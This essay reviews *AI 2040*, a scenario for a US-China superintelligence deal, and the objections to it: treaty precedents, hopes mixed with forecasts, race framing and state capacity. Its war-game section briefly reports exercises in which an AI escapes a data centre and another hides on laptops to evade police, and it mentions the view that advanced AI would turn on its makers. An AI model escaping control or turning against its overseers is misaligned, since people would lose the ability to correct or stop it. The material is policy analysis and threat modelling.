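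If a deal had the same chance of failing every year, a 48% chance of trouble within ten years would mean about 6% a year, and the typical deal would last a little under 11 years. The Iran deal lasted about two years and the START treaties lasted three decades, so the estimate is reasonable, but precedents this far apart could support almost any number between them.

Both also come from a list of agreements that failed, and some arms agreements have lasted much longer. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, although North Korea has left it. The Quincy Institute points out that the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia made most of the agreements that limited existing arsenals, while China usually stayed out. There is therefore little evidence about how China would behave under a treaty like the one in *AI 2040*.

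Kokotajlo sees two more differences between AI and nuclear weapons that should make an AI deal more attractive. A country's own nuclear weapons are very unlikely to turn on it, but he thinks advanced AI probably would under current conditions. A president also can't easily use nuclear weapons to become a dictator at home, whereas superintelligence would be useful for that. These are good reasons for restraint, but only for leaders who believe them. Soviet leaders already knew that a nuclear bomb could destroy a city, while today's leaders may still need to be persuaded of these risks from AI.

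### Hopes and forecasts in the same story

*AI 2040* presents itself as a recommendation, but one that is "plausible enough to aim for". Richard Ngo objects to this mixture, which he calls an "optimistic forecast". He says readers can't tell which parts its authors want, which they don't mind, and which they dislike but included for realism.

Ngo's main example is the date in the title. People hand control of the world to AIs in 2040, only two years after the story's chapter on alignment becoming a science. This could be the best future the authors can imagine, the most realistic of the good ones, or the one they thought would persuade the most people. Ngo wants a far slower handover and worries that the scenario will make one look politically impossible, because even people known for their caution seem to be recommending something so fast.

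Kokotajlo partly agrees. He told 80,000 Hours that the group had noticed the problem before publication and could have been clearer. His rule is to read the main recommendations as recommendations, and nearly everything else as a prediction of what would happen if governments followed them. This rule can be hard to apply, as with the scenario's payments to citizens. The group recommends a dividend with some foreign aid, but the scenario gives foreigners less than Americans because the group thinks American politicians would do that. In the long run, the group would prefer equal payments. A separate supplement, which most readers will never open, distinguishes many of the group's hopes from its predictions.

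In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi replies that a story has to follow one path, and that a story without dates would be even easier to dismiss. He adds that the authors would also like a slower handover. This is a fair defence of writing a story, but it doesn't answer Ngo's complaint, because a story can include dates and still mark which ones its authors hope for.

### Does writing about a race encourage one?

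Ngo's other political objection is that *AI 2040* treats a US-China race as the default. He expects AI to cause serious trouble inside both countries well before superintelligence. In the United States, Republicans fear that technology companies will censor them, while Democrats fear the power of entrepreneurs such as Elon Musk. China's leaders care greatly about stability, and powerful AI could give ordinary people new ways to express discontent. Both governments might therefore become cautious for largely unrelated reasons.

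Ngo thinks the Cold War supports this. Even at its height, civil rights and the Vietnam War divided Americans, and the country never competed with the Soviet Union as hard as it could have. He compares people who take an AI race for granted with the mathematician John von Neumann, who is said to have favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. Ngo thinks abstract reasoning about rivals led von Neumann to expect a conflict that the two countries avoided. If safety researchers keep telling governments that they are in a race, the governments may start to act as though they are.

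Zvi dislikes the race framing too, but thinks *AI 2040* would have lost its audience without it, because officials in Washington already talk about AI as a race. Kokotajlo gave Lawfare the same explanation, then conceded that Ngo may be right. He said it might have been better to deny that anyone can win such a race, since the winner would lose control of its AI.

There is little evidence about how much a scenario can influence a government. American officials were worrying about China long before *AI 2027*, so one more scenario probably changes little. But its authors can't easily claim that their work makes a good agreement more likely while denying that it could also make a race more likely.

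### Can each country borrow the other's strengths?

Friedman argues that *AI 2040* gives each country's government the other's strengths. In the scenario, the United States starts directing private companies the way China does, even though its laboratories and data centres have private owners, Congress controls spending, and courts hear challenges to the government's orders. China becomes as open to outside auditors as an American institution. In his view, a government that is good at one task, such as building power stations, isn't necessarily good at another, such as truthfully reporting what its military is doing, and fear of AI won't give it the abilities it lacks.

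Friedman also thinks the scenario explains China's change of mind too easily. In the scenario, Chinese leaders accept the deal once they understand how important superintelligence is. But they might understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI that foreigners can inspect. Both countries may want to avoid a disaster, yet there may be no division of power that both would accept. Friedman concludes that a scenario can't test a policy properly if it assumes the political change that the policy needs.

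Zvi doesn't address Friedman directly, but he answers many objections like these. He says that any complete account of the future includes unlikely events, as almost any past year shows. He adds that concessions often look impossible until the parties sign, and that people would have called the US government's response to Anthropic's Mythos model fantastical a few months earlier. The pandemic changed what governments were willing to do even faster. Kokotajlo similarly told 80,000 Hours that people in Washington know what is politically possible now but are bad at predicting what will be possible after AI has changed the world.

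The first reply works against anyone who rejects *AI 2040* merely because it contains a surprising event, but not against Friedman. He doubts one step that every version of the plan requires, the agreement between the two governments, rather than a long list of small improbabilities. Adding more routes to a deal helps little if the same conflict over power blocks all of them.

The possibility of sudden political change is a good reason not to dismiss the deal, but it doesn't show that the deal is likely. A sudden change could also lead to a war over Taiwan or a president who withdraws from the agreement. If politics is that unpredictable, the scenario's detailed account of what the two governments would do for eleven years after signing is also less credible.

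The best defence of *AI 2040* is that its authors never said the deal was likely. Kokotajlo told Axios, in a remark that Zvi quotes, that it is good to recommend what would be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen. This fully answers the charge that *AI 2040* is a bad forecast of whether there will be a deal, but it doesn't cover the many predictions about what would follow one. Those are the hardest to check, because people can test them only if governments first do something its authors consider improbable.

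Friedman suggests starting with narrower commitments, such as crisis hotlines, shared tests for specific dangerous capabilities, and limited inspections of data centres that both sides have declared civilian. Each could happen or fail within a few years, so forecasters could also make predictions about them and score the results. *AI 2040* would then describe a distant goal, and the governments could learn from the early steps whether it was achievable.

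### War games

Kokotajlo hopes people will also test plans by having somebody try to defeat them. His group has run about 100 role-playing exercises, most of which begin a few months before AI takes over AI research. Players do what they think their government, company or AI would really do. The presidents in these exercises often let the race continue until something alarming happens, such as an AI escaping from a data centre, and then abruptly cooperate to shut everything down, usually too late.

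Three or four games ended in the same strange position. Most of the world had stopped its data centres and was planning a slow, open restart. The US or China was secretly continuing with a small number of smuggled chips, and an escaped AI was moving between laptops to avoid the police. None of the games ran long enough to show who would win.

Different groups of players reached the same outcome, but this isn't independent evidence about governments. The group behind the games chose the starting point, and its own writing may have influenced what players thought was realistic. The Plan A games can't help estimate the chance of a deal, because they assume an informal one from the start.

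Games are better at finding weaknesses. Kokotajlo told Lawfare about the Japanese navy's preparations for the Battle of Midway in 1942. In one rehearsal, the officer playing the Americans placed their fleet to the north and wrecked the Japanese force. The planners dismissed the result because they assumed the Americans wouldn't know an attack was coming. The Americans did know, and the real battle went much like the rehearsal. For *AI 2040*, an equally uncomfortable game would have a Chinese leader who understands the risks of superintelligence and still refuses to sign.
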